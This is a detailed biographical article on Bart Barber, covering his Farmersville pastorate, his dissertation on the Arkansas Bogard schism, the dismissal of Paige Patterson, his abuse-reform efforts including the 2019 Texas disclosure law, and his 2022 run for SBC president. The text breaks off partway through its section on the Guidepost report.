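# Bart Barber: Pastor in Farmersville and President of the Southern Baptist Convention

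## Education and early pastorates, to 2006

Bart Barber is a Baptist pastor and church historian from Arkansas. He has led First Baptist Church in Farmersville, Texas, since 1999, and he was president of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, from June 2022 to June 2024. He was an unusual choice because other recent presidents were better known and had larger platforms, while his rural congregation numbers a few hundred. He owed much of his profile to Twitter, where he had nearly 17,000 followers when he was elected, according to Christianity Today's *In Another Win for Abuse Reform, SBC Elects Bart Barber as President* (2022). He had also been among the seminary trustees who pushed out Paige Patterson, a former SBC president, in 2018 over his response to abuse. Southern Baptists elected Barber the month after investigators published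 a highly critical report on how the denomination's leaders had handled sexual abuse allegations.

The disputes of his presidency are hard to follow without knowing who can tell whom what to do in the SBC. Mostly, nobody can.

### How the Southern Baptist Convention works

Baptists hold that each congregation governs itself and that no outside body can command it, a doctrine they call local church autonomy. The *Baptist Faith and Message 2000*, the Southern Baptist Convention's statement of faith, defines a church as an "autonomous local congregation of baptized believers" that operates "through democratic processes", and describes conventions of churches as "voluntary and advisory bodies". In its constitution, the Convention calls itself "independent and sovereign in its own sphere" and promises never to attempt any authority over a church. There are therefore no bishops, and each congregation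 hires its own pastor and can fire him.

Baptists in the South founded the Southern Baptist Convention in 1845, after breaking with northern Baptists over slavery, according to Ouachita Baptist University's *History of Arkansas Baptists*. Their stated purpose was to combine the churches' efforts for missions. By its own count, the convention now has more than fifty thousand churches and missions, most with fewer than two hundred people at weekly worship. It had 13.7 million members when Barber took office, but membership was falling fast. *We Will Never See a 10 Million Member Denomination Again* (Burge, 2026) puts the loss between 2020 and 2024 at 1.8 million.

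The churches of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) meet once a year through representatives called messengers. Each cooperating church may send two, plus one for every full percent of its undesignated income that it contributes to SBC causes or one for every $6,000 it contributes, up to a total of twelve, whatever its size. Messengers must attend to vote because the SBC's bylaws don't allow proxy voting. They approve the budget, elect officers and trustees, and pass resolutions, which are statements of opinion that bind no church. Organizers expected more than 11,000 messengers in Orlando in June 2026, according to *SBC tries to move on from abuse crisis* (Smietana, 2026). Changing the constitution requires a two-thirds vote at two consecutive annual meetings.

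The only action the convention can take against a church is to end its affiliation. To count as cooperating, a church must give money to SBC work and have a faith and practice that "closely identifies" with the statement of faith. It must not endorse ethnic discrimination or act against the convention's beliefs about sexual abuse. A Credentials Committee looks into doubtful cases, the Executive Committee rules on them, and a church that loses can appeal to the messengers. A church that is removed stops sending messengers, but the convention has no say over what it does next.

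The Executive Committee acts for the SBC between annual meetings. It handles the money and draws up the budget but has no control over the mission boards and seminaries, which answer to trustees whom the messengers elect. Most of the money comes through the Cooperative Program, a shared fund started in 1925. Churches contribute to their state convention, which keeps part and forwards the rest to the national body. Missions and church planting receive 73.2 percent of the national share, and the six seminaries receive 22 percent.

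The SBC president is a volunteer. Messengers elect him for a year at a time, and after two years he must step aside for at least one. He chairs the annual meeting and sits on the Executive Committee and the boards. "The SBC president is not a potentate," Barber said in *First Baptist Church of Farmersville pastor steps into national leadership role*, a profile by the local public radio station KETR. Before his election, the Biblical Recorder (2022) ran an interview he gave to Baptist Press, the denomination's news service, in which he described the job as protecting the messengers' rights, answering their questions and carrying out their instructions.

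The president's power comes mainly from appointments. The president names a Committee on Committees, which proposes a Committee on Nominations. That second committee spends the following year choosing candidates for the boards of every SBC agency and seminary. Messengers vote on both lists of nominees and can amend them. About a quarter of the seats on a typical board come up each year, so a single president changes little, but a long enough series of like-minded presidents can replace every member.

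Theological conservatives worked this out in the 1970s. They believed liberals had taken over the seminaries and agencies, and they wanted leaders who held the Bible to be inerrant, or free of error. Paul Pressler, a Houston judge, and Patterson, who then ran a Bible college in Dallas, organized a campaign to win the presidency ten years in a row. It began with Adrian Rogers's election in 1979, and by early 1989 conservatives held majorities on nearly every board. Supporters call this the Conservative Resurgence, while opponents call it the fundamentalist takeover. About 1,900 churches left for the Cooperative Baptist Fellowship, a moderate body.

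Conservatives in the SBC also revised its statement of faith in 2000, reserving the office of pastor for men. Christianity Today reported at the time that the SBC had adopted its first convention-wide confession only in 1925, during the national fight over theological liberalism, and had revised it in 1963.

Barber sides with the conservatives, who won, and says he is thankful for that history. But in 2022 he praised them specifically for stopping. When they declared victory, some state conventions still had not affirmed the 2000 statement and some SBC churches were still giving money to the moderates. The conservatives controlled every national institution, and in Barber's telling they were mature enough to call that sufficient. He takes a similar view of statements of faith. One written just for himself would be stricter, he told Baptist Press, but the *Baptist Faith and Message* contains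 what the messengers could agree to affirm together.

### From Lake City to Fort Worth

Barber grew up in small, rural Southern Baptist churches around Lake City, in northeastern Arkansas. He felt a call to the ministry at a Baptist summer camp when he was eleven and preached his first sermon at fifteen. New Hope Baptist Church in Black Oak took him on as pastor in June 1987, the summer before his last year of high school, according to First Baptist Church of Farmersville's *Bart Barber, Pastor*. He was seventeen and stayed a year. He recalled in the Baptist Press interview that in most of the churches he knew as a child, anyone who opposed government by congregational vote would have been dealt with "in short order".

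In 1988 Barber went to Baylor University in Waco, Texas, on a scholarship. He earned his BA in 1992 through Baylor's University Scholars program, with an emphasis on Greek and Hebrew. During his senior year he was also pastor of Pleasant Valley Baptist Church in Jonesboro, Texas. His first full-time post was at Mill Creek Baptist Church in Mill Creek, Oklahoma. He commuted from there for two years to Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in Fort Worth, one of the SBC's six seminaries, before Trinity Baptist Church in Royse City, Texas, called him. He finished his Master of Divinity, the standard degree for pastors, in 1996.

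The next year he went home to Lake City as interim pastor of First Baptist Church and also worked in the family business. In 1999, when he was still in his twenties, a church in Farmersville called him as pastor. It was his sixth church. While serving there, he enrolled in a doctoral program at Southwestern, majoring in church history and minoring in theology, and completed it in 2006.

One of his professors, the theologian James Leo Garrett, held that nobody is ready to debate an opponent until he can state the opponent's view so well that the opponent agrees with the description. Barber still quotes this rule. He calls it "a pretty high standard" and thinks it a good one, and his dissertation was about Baptists who fell far short of it.

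### The Bogard schism

The dissertation is titled "The Bogard Schism: An Arkansas Baptist Agrarian Revolt", according to the reading list in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Benjamin Marcus Bogard (1868–1951)*. Ben Bogard was the son of Kentucky tobacco tenant farmers. He moved to Arkansas in 1899 to lead a church in Searcy, became half-owner and editor of the newspaper *Arkansas Baptist* in 1901, and later founded his own denomination, the American Baptist Association.

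Arkansas Baptists fell out at their state convention's 1901 meeting in Paragould. The historian Tom Dillard gave the familiar account in a 2019 column for Arkansas Online, presenting the dispute as a revolt by Landmarkers against the convention. A rising group of younger Baptists had come to resent the convention's president, James P. Eagle, a wealthy planter, Confederate general and former governor. They objected to coordinating missions through a salaried secretary and accused Eagle of centralizing power at the expense of the local church. Their leaders were Bogard and W. A. Clark, another editor of the *Arkansas Baptist*, whom the convention had once passed over for office and later censured. In April 1902 the dissenters set up a rival General Association.

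In the 1850s, the Tennessee newspaper editor James R. Graves and his allies J. M. Pendleton and A. C. Dayton launched Landmarkism, a movement whose core belief was that only Baptist churches are valid churches. Historians have generally divided its history into an early phase of argument against other denominations and a later, "schismatic" phase, around 1900, that split Baptists. They have disagreed about how the later phase affected the SBC. William Wright Barnes thought that the Landmarkers' departure made a golden age possible. Stephen Stookey thought that the Landmarkism that remained held the convention together, while James Tull thought that it persisted at the grassroots and blocked cooperation with other Christians.

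Barber disputed the idea that Landmarkism was inherently schismatic. In *Who Moved My Old Landmark?*, the text of a lecture he gave at Campbellsville University in Kentucky in March 2014, Barber (2017) asks whether the Arkansas split was "a quarrel over Landmarkism or a quarrel among Landmarkers", and he was sure it was the latter.

The answer depends on what Landmarkism is, so he began by setting three conditions for a definition. The movement's chief architects must have agreed on every idea in the definition. Those ideas must feature prominently in what the architects wrote to explain and defend their position. Baptists outside the movement must also have rejected at least one of the ideas, or the definition would describe Baptists in general.

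Landmark Baptists believed that all Baptist churches, and no others, were true New Testament churches, so they considered a baptism or ordination by any other church void. They also refused even polite gestures that might suggest otherwise, such as listening to a Methodist preach.

Barber's method excludes several positions that people commonly associate with Landmarkism. Graves taught that an unbroken chain of Baptist churches ran back to the time of Christ, but Pendleton claimed only a succession of Baptist ideas. Pendleton also disagreed with Graves over closed communion, the practice of restricting the Lord's Supper to members of the local church. Hostility to mission boards, in the form of the "Gospel Missions" plan, came from another man, Tarleton Perry Crawford. Barber concedes in a footnote that his method is circular, since he identifies Landmarkism by its leaders and the leaders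 by their Landmarkism. He defends it by arguing that Graves, Pendleton and Dayton were there from the beginning and that Landmark Baptists themselves read and revered them.

With that definition in hand he went through the men who stayed with the state convention, and found Landmarkers everywhere:

- J. B. Moody, who led the convention's defense, had written the introduction to an edition of Pendleton's *An Old Landmark Re-Set*.
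- O. L. Hailey, another early supporter, was Graves's son-in-law.
- J. W. Conger, president of Ouachita, advertised the college's Landmark soundness to prospective students. He also presented the convention's call for the removal of William Whitsitt, a seminary president whose account of Baptist origins had outraged Landmark Baptists.
- Second Baptist Church in Little Rock, the convention's flagship, called a nationally known Landmark champion, John T. Christian, as pastor at the height of the controversy.

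Eagle's and Bogard's home churches belonged to the same local association, whose statement of faith summarized a manual by Pendleton. Barber could not find any leader on the convention's side whose Landmark views were moderate rather than strong.

In the negotiations of 1901 and 1902, the dissenters demanded limits on the influence of city churches in the convention and an end to using mission offerings to pay executives' salaries in Little Rock. None of their demands touched on Landmark themes as Barber defines them. Their newspaper called the convention's board a "church trust", borrowing the language that farmers used against monopolies, and complained of a "cult of the city and town churches". Barber explains the schism as rural populism in church, and argues that it owed more to William Jennings Bryan and Jeff Davis, politicians who spoke for the countryside, than to Graves and Pendleton.

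The breakaway group took the Landmark name only after the split. In January 1901 the *Arkansas Baptist* still described the state convention as "regular and representative". In December, after Paragould, the paper began accusing the convention of betraying Landmarkism, starting with an anonymous article called "Old Landmarks Restated". Barber observes that only the title was new and that the rest was the usual complaint about combinations and extravagant salaries. Bogard then quoted Graves to prove that Graves had opposed conventions. In mid-1902 the paper became the *Landmark Baptist*.

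Barber finds the motive in Graves's theory of succession. Under that theory, the true church was a single line reaching back to Christ, and anyone who left it was an apostate. The dissenters had left the convention, so they needed to show that the convention had already left the true church.

The convention's supporters responded in their own paper, the *Baptist Advance*, that they were the real Landmarkers. Hailey wrote that his father-in-law had taken a vigorous part in conventions. Another contributor, Giles Taylor, argued in 1903 that the sovereignty of a local church was "limited to its own sphere", so neither the convention nor a church could dictate to the other. This is very close to the wording of the SBC constitution and to the position Barber later held as president. The argument over pedigree lasted for decades. In 1948 the state convention was still handing out a list of the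 founders of the denominations, which began with the Baptists (A.D. 32, Jesus Christ) and ended with the Landmark Baptist Association (about 1902, B. Bogard).

The social half of this thesis was not entirely new, since E. Glenn Hinson's earlier history of Arkansas Baptists had traced the split to divisions between uplanders and lowlanders, and between poor and wealthy. The pattern of departures also fits. Dillard notes that rural churches, and those with fewer than 73 members, tended to join the General Association, while the larger county-seat churches stayed. Barber added the claim that Landmarkism did not cause the break at all, which depends heavily on how he defines Landmarkism. Dillard counts suspicion of any organization above the congregation as a Landmark belief. By that definition, a protest against salaried secretaries is a Landmark protest, and Barber rules out Landmarkism as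 the cause only by defining it more narrowly. The dissenters could point to Graves, who attacked the structure of the SBC in 1859. Barber's evidence about timing is harder to dismiss, because only after the fight did the dissenters say the convention was abandoning Landmarkism, which is odd if they already believed it.

By 2022 Barber was using this history to argue about the present. Nineteenth-century Baptists, he told Baptist Press, had split over whether to pay preachers, over mission methods, over the Civil War and over "populist agrarianism". Since 1925, when the SBC adopted both the Cooperative Program and a statement of faith, it had settled its major controversies by voting, and the losers had by and large stayed. He called the result "a golden age of Southern Baptist unity". (The 1,900 churches that left after the Conservative Resurgence are a sizable exception.)

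Barber cited the Arkansas schism as an example of how not to handle disagreements. "We split over things that were foolish," he said, and he recommended his dissertation to anyone who wanted the details. He saw nothing "substantive or doctrinal" still separating Southern Baptists from the successors of those who left. If elected president, he hoped to attend one of their annual meetings and tell them so.

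## Pastor, blogger and denominational committee member, 1999-2021

### The church in Farmersville

Farmersville is a town of about 3,500 people north of Dallas. First Baptist Church has a congregation of roughly 320 to 350, though Religion News Service's *Bart Barber wants the SBC to regain its rural soul* (2022) describes an 11 a.m. service with about a hundred people. The church baptizes 14 to 17 people in a typical year.

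Members hold a business meeting every month except December, where they vote on Barber's proposals and sometimes reject them. He told Baptist Press, in the interview that the Biblical Recorder ran, that after a defeat he concludes either that the members were right or that he needs to argue better next time. He thought this was useful preparation for the SBC presidency, because the annual meeting works more like a small church's business meeting than like decision-making in a megachurch. He said that many church members today would rather leave decisions to the pastor, so he tries to "entice congregants into congregationalism". He considers voting part of their training as Christians because it makes them think and pray about what the church is for.

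The church sends 10 percent of its undesignated receipts to the Cooperative Program. Baptist Press had reported 12.4 percent, but Barber corrected the figure downward, explaining that a large December gift had counted toward the following year. The church had also just collected more than $75,000 for the Lottie Moon Christmas Offering, the SBC's annual appeal for overseas missions.

In 2012 the church took on a mission of its own. The SBC's International Mission Board was asking churches to adopt an "unengaged, unreached people group", one with few or no Christians and no missionaries working among them. Barber spent a week that May researching a shortlist of nine. One group lived in Mexico and had no Christian materials in its own language, which was dying out under pressure from Spanish. Barber wondered on his blog why anyone should spend years translating into that language when the group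 could hear the gospel in Spanish. He had already questioned the missionary rule that people must hear the gospel in their "heart language", pointing out that the apostles wrote in Greek to readers across a multilingual empire. He limited the argument to people who also spoke a common language, and he supported translation for everyone else.

The church chose a group in the Casamance, a region of Senegal with a long-running armed conflict. Barber and a deacon made the first visit in August 2012, and a few people converted. They went back with two others in January 2013. Starting a church proved harder than winning converts, because landmines and fighting had closed off much of the farmland and new believers kept leaving to look for work in Dakar and other towns. Barber recalled walking between villages while shells landed five kilometers away. The congregation eventually had its own pastors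 and weekly worship before COVID-19 stopped the visits.

### Praisegod Barebones

Barber started his blog, Praisegod Barebones, in 2006, naming it after Praise-God Barebone (c. 1596–1679), an English leather-seller and lay preacher. Barebone sat in the parliament of 1653, which lasted five months, and critics called it Barebone's Parliament "out of contempt", according to Bible Study Tools' *Praise-God Barebone*. *Dem Barebones* (2009) notes that he wrote a tract in favor of infant baptism in 1642, whereas Baptists baptize only believers.

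Southern Baptist blogging was then at its height. Wade Burleson, an Oklahoma pastor and a trustee of the International Mission Board, had begun using his blog in late 2005 to attack the board's new rules for missionary candidates. The board barred him from committee work and voted to stop trustees from criticizing its decisions in public. Many people credited Burleson and other bloggers with the surprise election of Frank Page as SBC president in June 2006. According to Baptist News Global, several of the best-known bloggers, including Marty Duren and Benjamin Cole, quit blogging about the SBC a year later, while Burleson promised to redouble his efforts.

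Barber liked blogging, though he was no ally of Burleson's. In an email interview for the Southern Baptist Texan's *Baptist bloggers wielding influence, getting press in watershed year*, he called blogs "an extremely democratic form of expression" and compared them to the cheap religious pamphlets of the 1600s, which Baptists had used to work out their theology. He said that if an "information oligarchy" had ever existed in the SBC, blogs had weakened it. He also admitted that without an editor he was more likely to write in a harsher tone than he would use in person.

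Most of his posts are about churches and how they should work together. He wrote at length on what makes a church valid, and he opposed the "Camel method", a way of evangelizing Muslims that starts from the Qur'an. In *Materials Toward a History of Feet Washing by R. L. Vaughn* (2008), he told readers he would be hard to find for a while because his church was about to consider a new constitution and bylaws.

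*Aaron Weaver's "James M. Dunn and Soul Freedom" and Baptist Identity* (2011) is Barber's fullest account of why Baptists govern themselves as they do. Weaver, another blogger, had written a book about James Dunn, a campaigner for religious liberty and a hero to the moderates who lost control of the SBC. Barber praised the book and used it to compare three theories of what is central to being a Baptist.

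Dunn's answer was soul freedom, an idea he took from the earlier theologian E. Y. Mullins. He held that each person is free before God, and that congregational voting, local autonomy and religious liberty all follow from that. Barber thought the idea had too little support in the Bible to be the basis for all three. Dunn appealed to the verse in Genesis about people being made in God's image, but interpreters disagree widely about what that means. Barber also expected the growth of Calvinism among young American Christians to hurt a theory that depends so heavily on human freedom.

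The historian Nathan Finn put the gospel at the center instead. In his view, God changes people through conversion, which makes them fit to be members of Baptist churches. Religious liberty is a practical arrangement that is good because the gospel spreads best where people are free. Barber expected this theory to spread but saw two problems with it. Many people who want to emphasize the gospel regard distinctively Baptist beliefs as a threat to unity with other evangelicals. The theory also implies that Christians who aren't Baptists are wrong about salvation, at least in some secondary way, and not just about how to run a church.

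Barber preferred a third theory, the lordship of Christ, which he credited to the theologian Malcolm Yarnell. In this theory, Christ rules the church and has given limited authority to congregations and to the state, and neither may exceed it. Local autonomy then means refusing to place a church under any office that Christ did not establish. Religious liberty follows because Christ never gave the state authority over faith. One weakness, which Barber did not address, is that Presbyterians and Catholics also believe Christ is Lord of the church, so the argument leads to Baptist conclusions only for someone who already thinks the New Testament teaches Baptist church government. But the theory does explain why Barber treats a congregation's vote as a way to find out what Christ wants, and not only as a democratic custom.

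Earlier that December he had discussed a proposal to rename the SBC. He had heard no good reason for it, and he objected that the leaders considering it were defying an earlier vote of the messengers. But he would gladly accept a new name if the SBC merged with smaller conservative Baptist groups, including those descended from the Arkansas schism he had studied for his dissertation.

In August 2014, after hearing that the International Mission Board's search committee wanted David Platt, a popular preacher and author, as the board's next president, Barber begged the trustees to choose someone else. Platt's church gave little to the Cooperative Program, and Platt had said he was still "wrestling" with how it fitted his congregation. Barber usually disliked hearing anyone criticize a church's giving, because churches are autonomous, but he made an exception for a man who wanted to run the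 agency that received more than half of the national money. He also predicted that Platt would divide people. The trustees elected Platt anyway.

The next day's post, *The Cooperative Program Is More than a Money Trail* (2014), gave the principle behind the objection. Barber described the program as a form of polity in which churches plan a budget together, and none gets exactly the budget it would have written alone. The agencies agree not to compete for donations, which saves money on fundraisers. He argued that a church that dislikes its state convention's budget should go to the microphone and try to change it before withdrawing.

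His own church had once bypassed the shared fund, sending money directly to Southwestern Seminary after its former state body, the Baptist General Convention of Texas, capped what it would pass on to the seminary. Barber was struck by how quickly invitations arrived and the church's name appeared in printed programs, although it was giving no more than before. The episode is an awkward example for someone telling other churches to stay and argue, since his church now belongs to a rival state convention. He described the direct giving as limited to a single transitional year and said the church returned to the shared fund as soon as it could.

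### Seminary trustee and the Patterson case

Barber also collected a series of denominational jobs:

- adjunct teacher at Southwestern Seminary, 2006–09
- member of the SBC's Committee on Committees, 2008
- executive board of the Southern Baptists of Texas Convention, 2008–14, including a period as chairman
- trustee of Southwestern Seminary, 2009–19
- first vice president of the SBC, 2013–14
- member of the SBC's Resolutions Committee, 2021

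Burleson opposed Barber's nomination as a trustee from the floor of the 2009 annual meeting, arguing that no seminary should have its own employee on its board. Messengers elected Barber anyway. The two men were still arguing about it nine years later. Barber said he had resigned from teaching when the idea of becoming a trustee first came up, and had told Burleson so. In *All Eyes on the Trustees of Southwestern Seminary* (2018), Burleson denied hearing of any resignation and asked for the emails. He called Barber's seat an example of how the seminary rewarded loyalty to Paige Patterson, its president since 2003.

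Barber was loyal to Patterson. In 2011 he had joked about slipping food under the table to Patterson's dogs. He believed that good trustees don't blog about their board's business, but he defended the right of messengers to question trustees and expect answers. He later told Baptist Press that he had been poorly informed as a trustee and had not asked questions he should have.

In April 2018 old remarks by Patterson about domestic violence and women's looks resurfaced and caused an outcry. The trustees met on May 22 and finished at 3:09 the next morning, after more than 13 hours behind closed doors. They made Patterson president emeritus. They also said there was evidence that he had complied with the laws on reporting abuse, according to The Pathway (2018). On May 30 the seminary board's executive committee, which included Barber, dismissed him altogether. The Kentucky Baptist Convention's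 *SBC resolutions affirm women, denounce abuse* links the dismissal to his alleged mishandling of a student's report of rape.

Barber gave a different reason for his vote. At the SBC annual meeting in June, a messenger moved to remove the trustees who had dismissed Patterson, and Barber rose to defend them. SBC Voices' *Bart Barber's Powerful Statement* has the full text. He said he was probably the last member of the committee to be convinced, and he told the messengers what had convinced him:

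- During a review of the seminary's finances, Patterson tried to have the trustee leading it removed from the board.
- In April he ignored the board chairman's request to consult him before responding to the outcry, and then had to apologize for what he had put out.
- He refused to attend one meeting of the committee after another.
- Once he was president emeritus, his lawyer challenged the legal validity of the board's decisions.

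Barber said, "We are Baptists. We have no popes." He argued that punishing trustees for a hard decision would leave the messengers with no one to hold seminary presidents to account. He praised Patterson's preaching and his promotion of women scholars, and he passed no judgment on how Patterson had treated abused women.

*Executive Committee Should Rescind Paige Patterson's Firing* (2018) objects that the committee acted hastily and gave Patterson no hearing, since he was preaching abroad. Barber's account only partly answers this objection. Patterson had skipped earlier meetings, but he spent about two and a half hours with the full board on May 22–23, and the lawyer's challenge came afterwards. The messengers left the trustees in place. In October the full seminary board upheld the dismissal, and Barber told Baptist Press that he had dreaded the meeting so much that he forbade his family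 to attend.

### Early work on sexual abuse

Barber had tried to get the SBC to act on abuse two years before Patterson's downfall. In March 2016 he wrote that a clear majority of the women who came to him for pastoral counseling had been molested. Most of the abuse had happened outside churches, he wrote, but too much had happened in them. He feared that "the worst days of church sexual misconduct may be ahead of us" (Allen, 2016, *Pastor seeks higher standard for reporting sexual abuse*).

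In his draft resolution, Barber tried to address abuse without giving anyone authority over a local church. *On Sexual Predation in the Southern Baptist Family* (Barber, 2016) called for messengers to endorse expelling three kinds of churches: those that knowingly and unrepentantly put a sexual offender in charge of children or other vulnerable people, those that did not treat a history of sexual predation as a bar to ordained ministry, and those that tried to stop victims or others from reporting. The Executive Committee had told the convention in 2008 that messengers could already expel a church for any reason, and that knowingly employing an offender would justify it. Barber also urged Southern Baptists to consider withholding support from ministries that silenced victims, and he wrote that trained investigators working for the authorities were the best people to distinguish true accusations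 from false ones.

Christa Brown, an advocate for abuse survivors, welcomed Barber's concern but expected nothing to come of the draft. She wrote in *What's wrong with the "sexual predation" resolution* that a resolution is "just talk". The SBC still sent survivors back to the church of the pastor they were accusing, and she wanted an office with trained staff where they could report safely. The lack of such an office was a serious gap, because Barber's draft called for expulsion "upon suitable evidence" but gave nobody the job of collecting it.

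Barber's proposed resolution never came to a vote. *SBC resolutions address culture, ministry concerns* (Strode, 2016) reported that the Resolutions Committee chose not to act on it and presented 12 others that year, on subjects including the Confederate flag and the national motto. In 2018, messengers adopted a resolution against abuse almost unanimously. In 2021, they completed a constitutional change that made a church's conduct on sexual abuse a condition of membership, which was the core of what Barber had proposed five years earlier.

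His next attempt was a state law. In February 2019 a Houston Chronicle investigation detailed hundreds of cases of abuse in Southern Baptist churches. Some offenders had moved from one church to another. Because every Baptist church hires its own pastor, a warning has to come from his previous church, which might fear a lawsuit. Barber and another Texas pastor, Ben Wright, recruited Scott Sanford, a Republican state representative and church staff member, to introduce a bill. Baptist Standard's *House approves bill to shield churches that report predators* says the SBC's public policy agency, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, helped draft it. *2019 Texas law seen as a model to protect churches*, in the news column Filings (2022), quotes a later Baptist Press description of the legislation as "initially written by" Barber. Both accounts can be true if he wrote the first version.

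House Bill 4345 protects charities, including churches, and their employees, volunteers and independent contractors from civil liability when they pass on certain allegations. The enacted wording in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Text* (2019) requires the speaker to act in good faith and reasonably believe the information is true. The protection covers allegations that someone who worked or volunteered for the charity, or for an associated one, committed sexual misconduct, abuse, harassment or a listed sexual crime. No criminal charge or conviction is necessary.

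The protection covers disclosure only to the accused person's current or prospective employer. As introduced, the bill had no such limit, according to the Texas Legislature's *relating to the disclosure by charitable organizations of allegations of sexual misconduct*. A church that warns another church's search committee is therefore protected, but the law gives it no immunity for publishing the same allegation online. If the state's child-abuse law required a report to the authorities, the immunity applies only once someone has made it. People who act maliciously or disclose their own offenses get no protection.

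The House passed the bill 141–0 and the Senate 31–0, and the governor signed it on June 10, 2019. The law suited Barber's view of the SBC because it helped churches warn each other without creating any office above them. It doesn't require anyone to give a warning, or a hiring church to ask for one. Wright told the Biblical Recorder that it would not solve every problem. SBC leaders endorsed laws of this kind at the annual meeting that June, and Christianity Today gave Barber part of the credit for the Texas law.

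By 2021 Barber was on the Resolutions Committee. That year it proposed that anyone who has committed sexual abuse is "permanently disqualified from holding the office of pastor". Barber wrote in *A Statement on Johnny Hunt's "Restoration"* (2022) that he had contributed significantly to the text. Some messengers objected that the proposal would bar a man for something he did as a child. Mike Hibbard, a Missouri pastor, said it disregarded God's power to forgive and change people, and asked who would have expected Saul the Pharisee to become the apostle Paul.

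Barber replied that forgiveness and fitness for office are separate questions (Burgess, 2021, *Southern Baptist Convention takes stronger stand on sexual abuse*). He argued that the Bible sets some qualifications for pastors that have nothing to do with sin, so God can forgive a man who still may not lead a church. The messengers adopted the resolution. A church could still hire a former abuser, but it now risked expulsion under the constitutional amendment approved at the same meeting.

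## Election in 2022, the abuse crisis and re-election in 2023

### A late candidate

Ed Litton, the Alabama pastor who became SBC president in 2021, announced in March 2022 that he would not seek a second term. He had admitted using another pastor's sermons without credit, and the controversy overshadowed his presidency. Christianity Today reported that he was the first president in 40 years not to win a second year. Willy Rice, a megachurch pastor in Clearwater, Florida, became a favorite to succeed him. But Rice's church had ordained a deacon who admitted having sex with an 18-year-old student when he was a schoolteacher in the mid-2000s. Rice called the ordination a mistake and withdrew on April 6, according to Religion News Service's *Willy Rice, SBC presidential candidate, drops out* (2022).

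Barber entered the race the next day. For several years he had turned down requests to run because he thought he could do more good as "a simple pastor with a social media account". In *Q&A with Bart Barber, candidate for SBC president* (2022), he told The Alabama Baptist that further disruption in the months before the annual meeting had worn down his stubbornness. Two other candidates were already running: Robin Hadaway, a former missionary who taught at a seminary, and Tom Ascol, a Florida pastor backed by the Conservative Baptist Network, which says the SBC is drifting left.

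### What Barber ran on

In an interview that the Biblical Recorder ran in May, Barber said the three duties he assigned to the president (protecting the messengers' rights, answering their questions and carrying out their instructions) leave little room for a program. Arriving like "a new sheriff in town" and pushing a personal agenda would contradict his view of Baptist polity, the way Baptists govern themselves. The one initiative he mentioned was better training for trustees, which he defended by saying that messengers had already been asking for it.

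To Barber, protecting messengers' rights meant following the rules of order and giving people a fair chance at the microphone, though not everyone would get to speak. Messengers can vote to end a debate, and Barber, who had been cut off that way himself, thought their decision mattered more than his speech. Answering questions was mostly the Executive Committee's job, but the president could press the committee for good answers. To explain the third duty, he cited 2021, when messengers ordered Litton to appoint a task force on sexual abuse. Barber said a president could legally fill such a group with people who had voted against creating it, "but it would be wrong".

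Barber had little patience with the complaint that an elite ran the SBC. Every cooperating church could send messengers in June, and in his view the real elitists were people who lost votes and still expected to get their way. He opposed remote voting because a technical failure during an important vote would feed conspiracy theories, and he cited the chaos of the Iowa Democratic caucuses. Requiring messengers to vote in person leaves decisions to the people who can afford the trip. Fewer than 7,000 voted for president that year, in a denomination of 13.7 million. Barber listed this objection among the major criticisms of the SBC in a July post on his blog.

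Barber also wanted Southern Baptists to agree on a "reasonable standard" that an accusation must meet before anyone takes it seriously. He gave two examples from that day's Twitter. Rod Martin had written, without offering evidence, that SBC leaders would have thrown out the Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon. Tom Buck had publicly wondered whether Barber agreed with something Barber's friend had said, and Barber called this guilt by association. He believed many Southern Baptists disliked this kind of talk but were afraid to say so. In the Southern Baptist Texan's *SBC President Candidate Q&A*, he called them "an army of peacemakers" and hoped to give them courage.

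He applied the same standard to claims of liberal drift, and saw no evidence of a "systemic" drift as severe as some people alleged. Some churches had come to affirm same-sex relationships, he said, but they had eventually left because those views could not succeed in the SBC. His own doctrinal worries were unfashionable. He thought commitment to congregational government was as weak as it had ever been in the SBC, and he disliked that some churches were ready to accept infant baptism.

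Barber's view of critical race theory was closer to his opponents' view than their rhetoric suggested. He described it as a legal theory which holds that the ordinary approach to law in the United States has failed racial minorities and that something else must be tried. He rejected it because he thought its supporters were willing to give up biblical ideas of fairness. But he said the same ideas of fairness required proof from people who accused other Southern Baptists of believing the theory, and he said few Southern Baptists believed it. He compared racial reconciliation to the way any pastor notices people on the edge of a congregation and gives them something to do. The comparison is friendly but weak, since a newcomer to a church has usually not been kept out by law or custom.

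Barber called himself a "comparatively strict complementarian", someone who holds that men and women have equal worth but different roles. At his Farmersville church, women did not preach, serve as deacons or teach Sunday school classes that included men. He read the SBC's statement of faith as barring women from every pastoral post, not just senior pastor, according to the Associated Press' *Texas pastor Bart Barber elected Southern Baptist president*. But he was happy for women to lead SBC boards and committees. He argued that the Bible doesn't mention boards, so its limits on who may be a pastor don't apply to them.

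### Ascol's case for a change of direction

Ascol had been pastor of Grace Baptist Church in Cape Coral since 1986 and led Founders Ministries, which had long criticized the SBC's direction. He argued in the Southern Baptist Texan's *SBC President Candidate Q&A* that Southern Baptists were drifting in ways that made their belief in an inerrant Bible "largely theoretical". They still professed it, but he doubted that they trusted the Bible to be sufficient. In his view, too many thought they needed "worldly wisdom" to deal with racism, misogyny and abuse.

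He pointed mainly to Resolution 9, which messengers adopted in 2019. By his summary, it described critical race theory and intersectionality to churches as useful analytical tools. He also cited seminary professors and mission board leaders who, he said, had explained away violence during the 2020 protests. On women, he complained that people had turned the statement of faith into "a wax nose to fit almost any face". Some said a woman could do a pastor's work without holding the office, and others said she could hold the office as long as she wasn't the senior pastor. He wanted a renewed fear of God in the churches and open discussion of these issues.

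Barber and Ascol agreed on more than it seemed during the campaign. Both rejected critical race theory and women pastors, and both wanted better-trained trustees. They differed over what would count as evidence of drift. Barber looked at who controlled the institutions and whether liberal churches were able to stay in the convention. Ascol thought that leaders could affirm the whole statement of faith and still absorb the surrounding culture, so Barber's test could not detect the problem that worried Ascol. The weakness of Ascol's position is that it is very hard to say what would disprove it.

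### The Guidepost report

In 2021 Ronnie Floyd, the president of the Executive Committee, hired the firm Guidepost Solutions for a limited review of how the committee handled abuse. Messengers objected to letting the committee supervise an investigation of itself. They voted overwhelmingly to have a task force oversee the review and to expand it to cover the years since 2000. They also directed the committee to waive attorney-client privilege, which it agreed to do in October after weeks of argument. The investigators conducted about 330 interviews and published their findings in May 2022, three weeks before the election.

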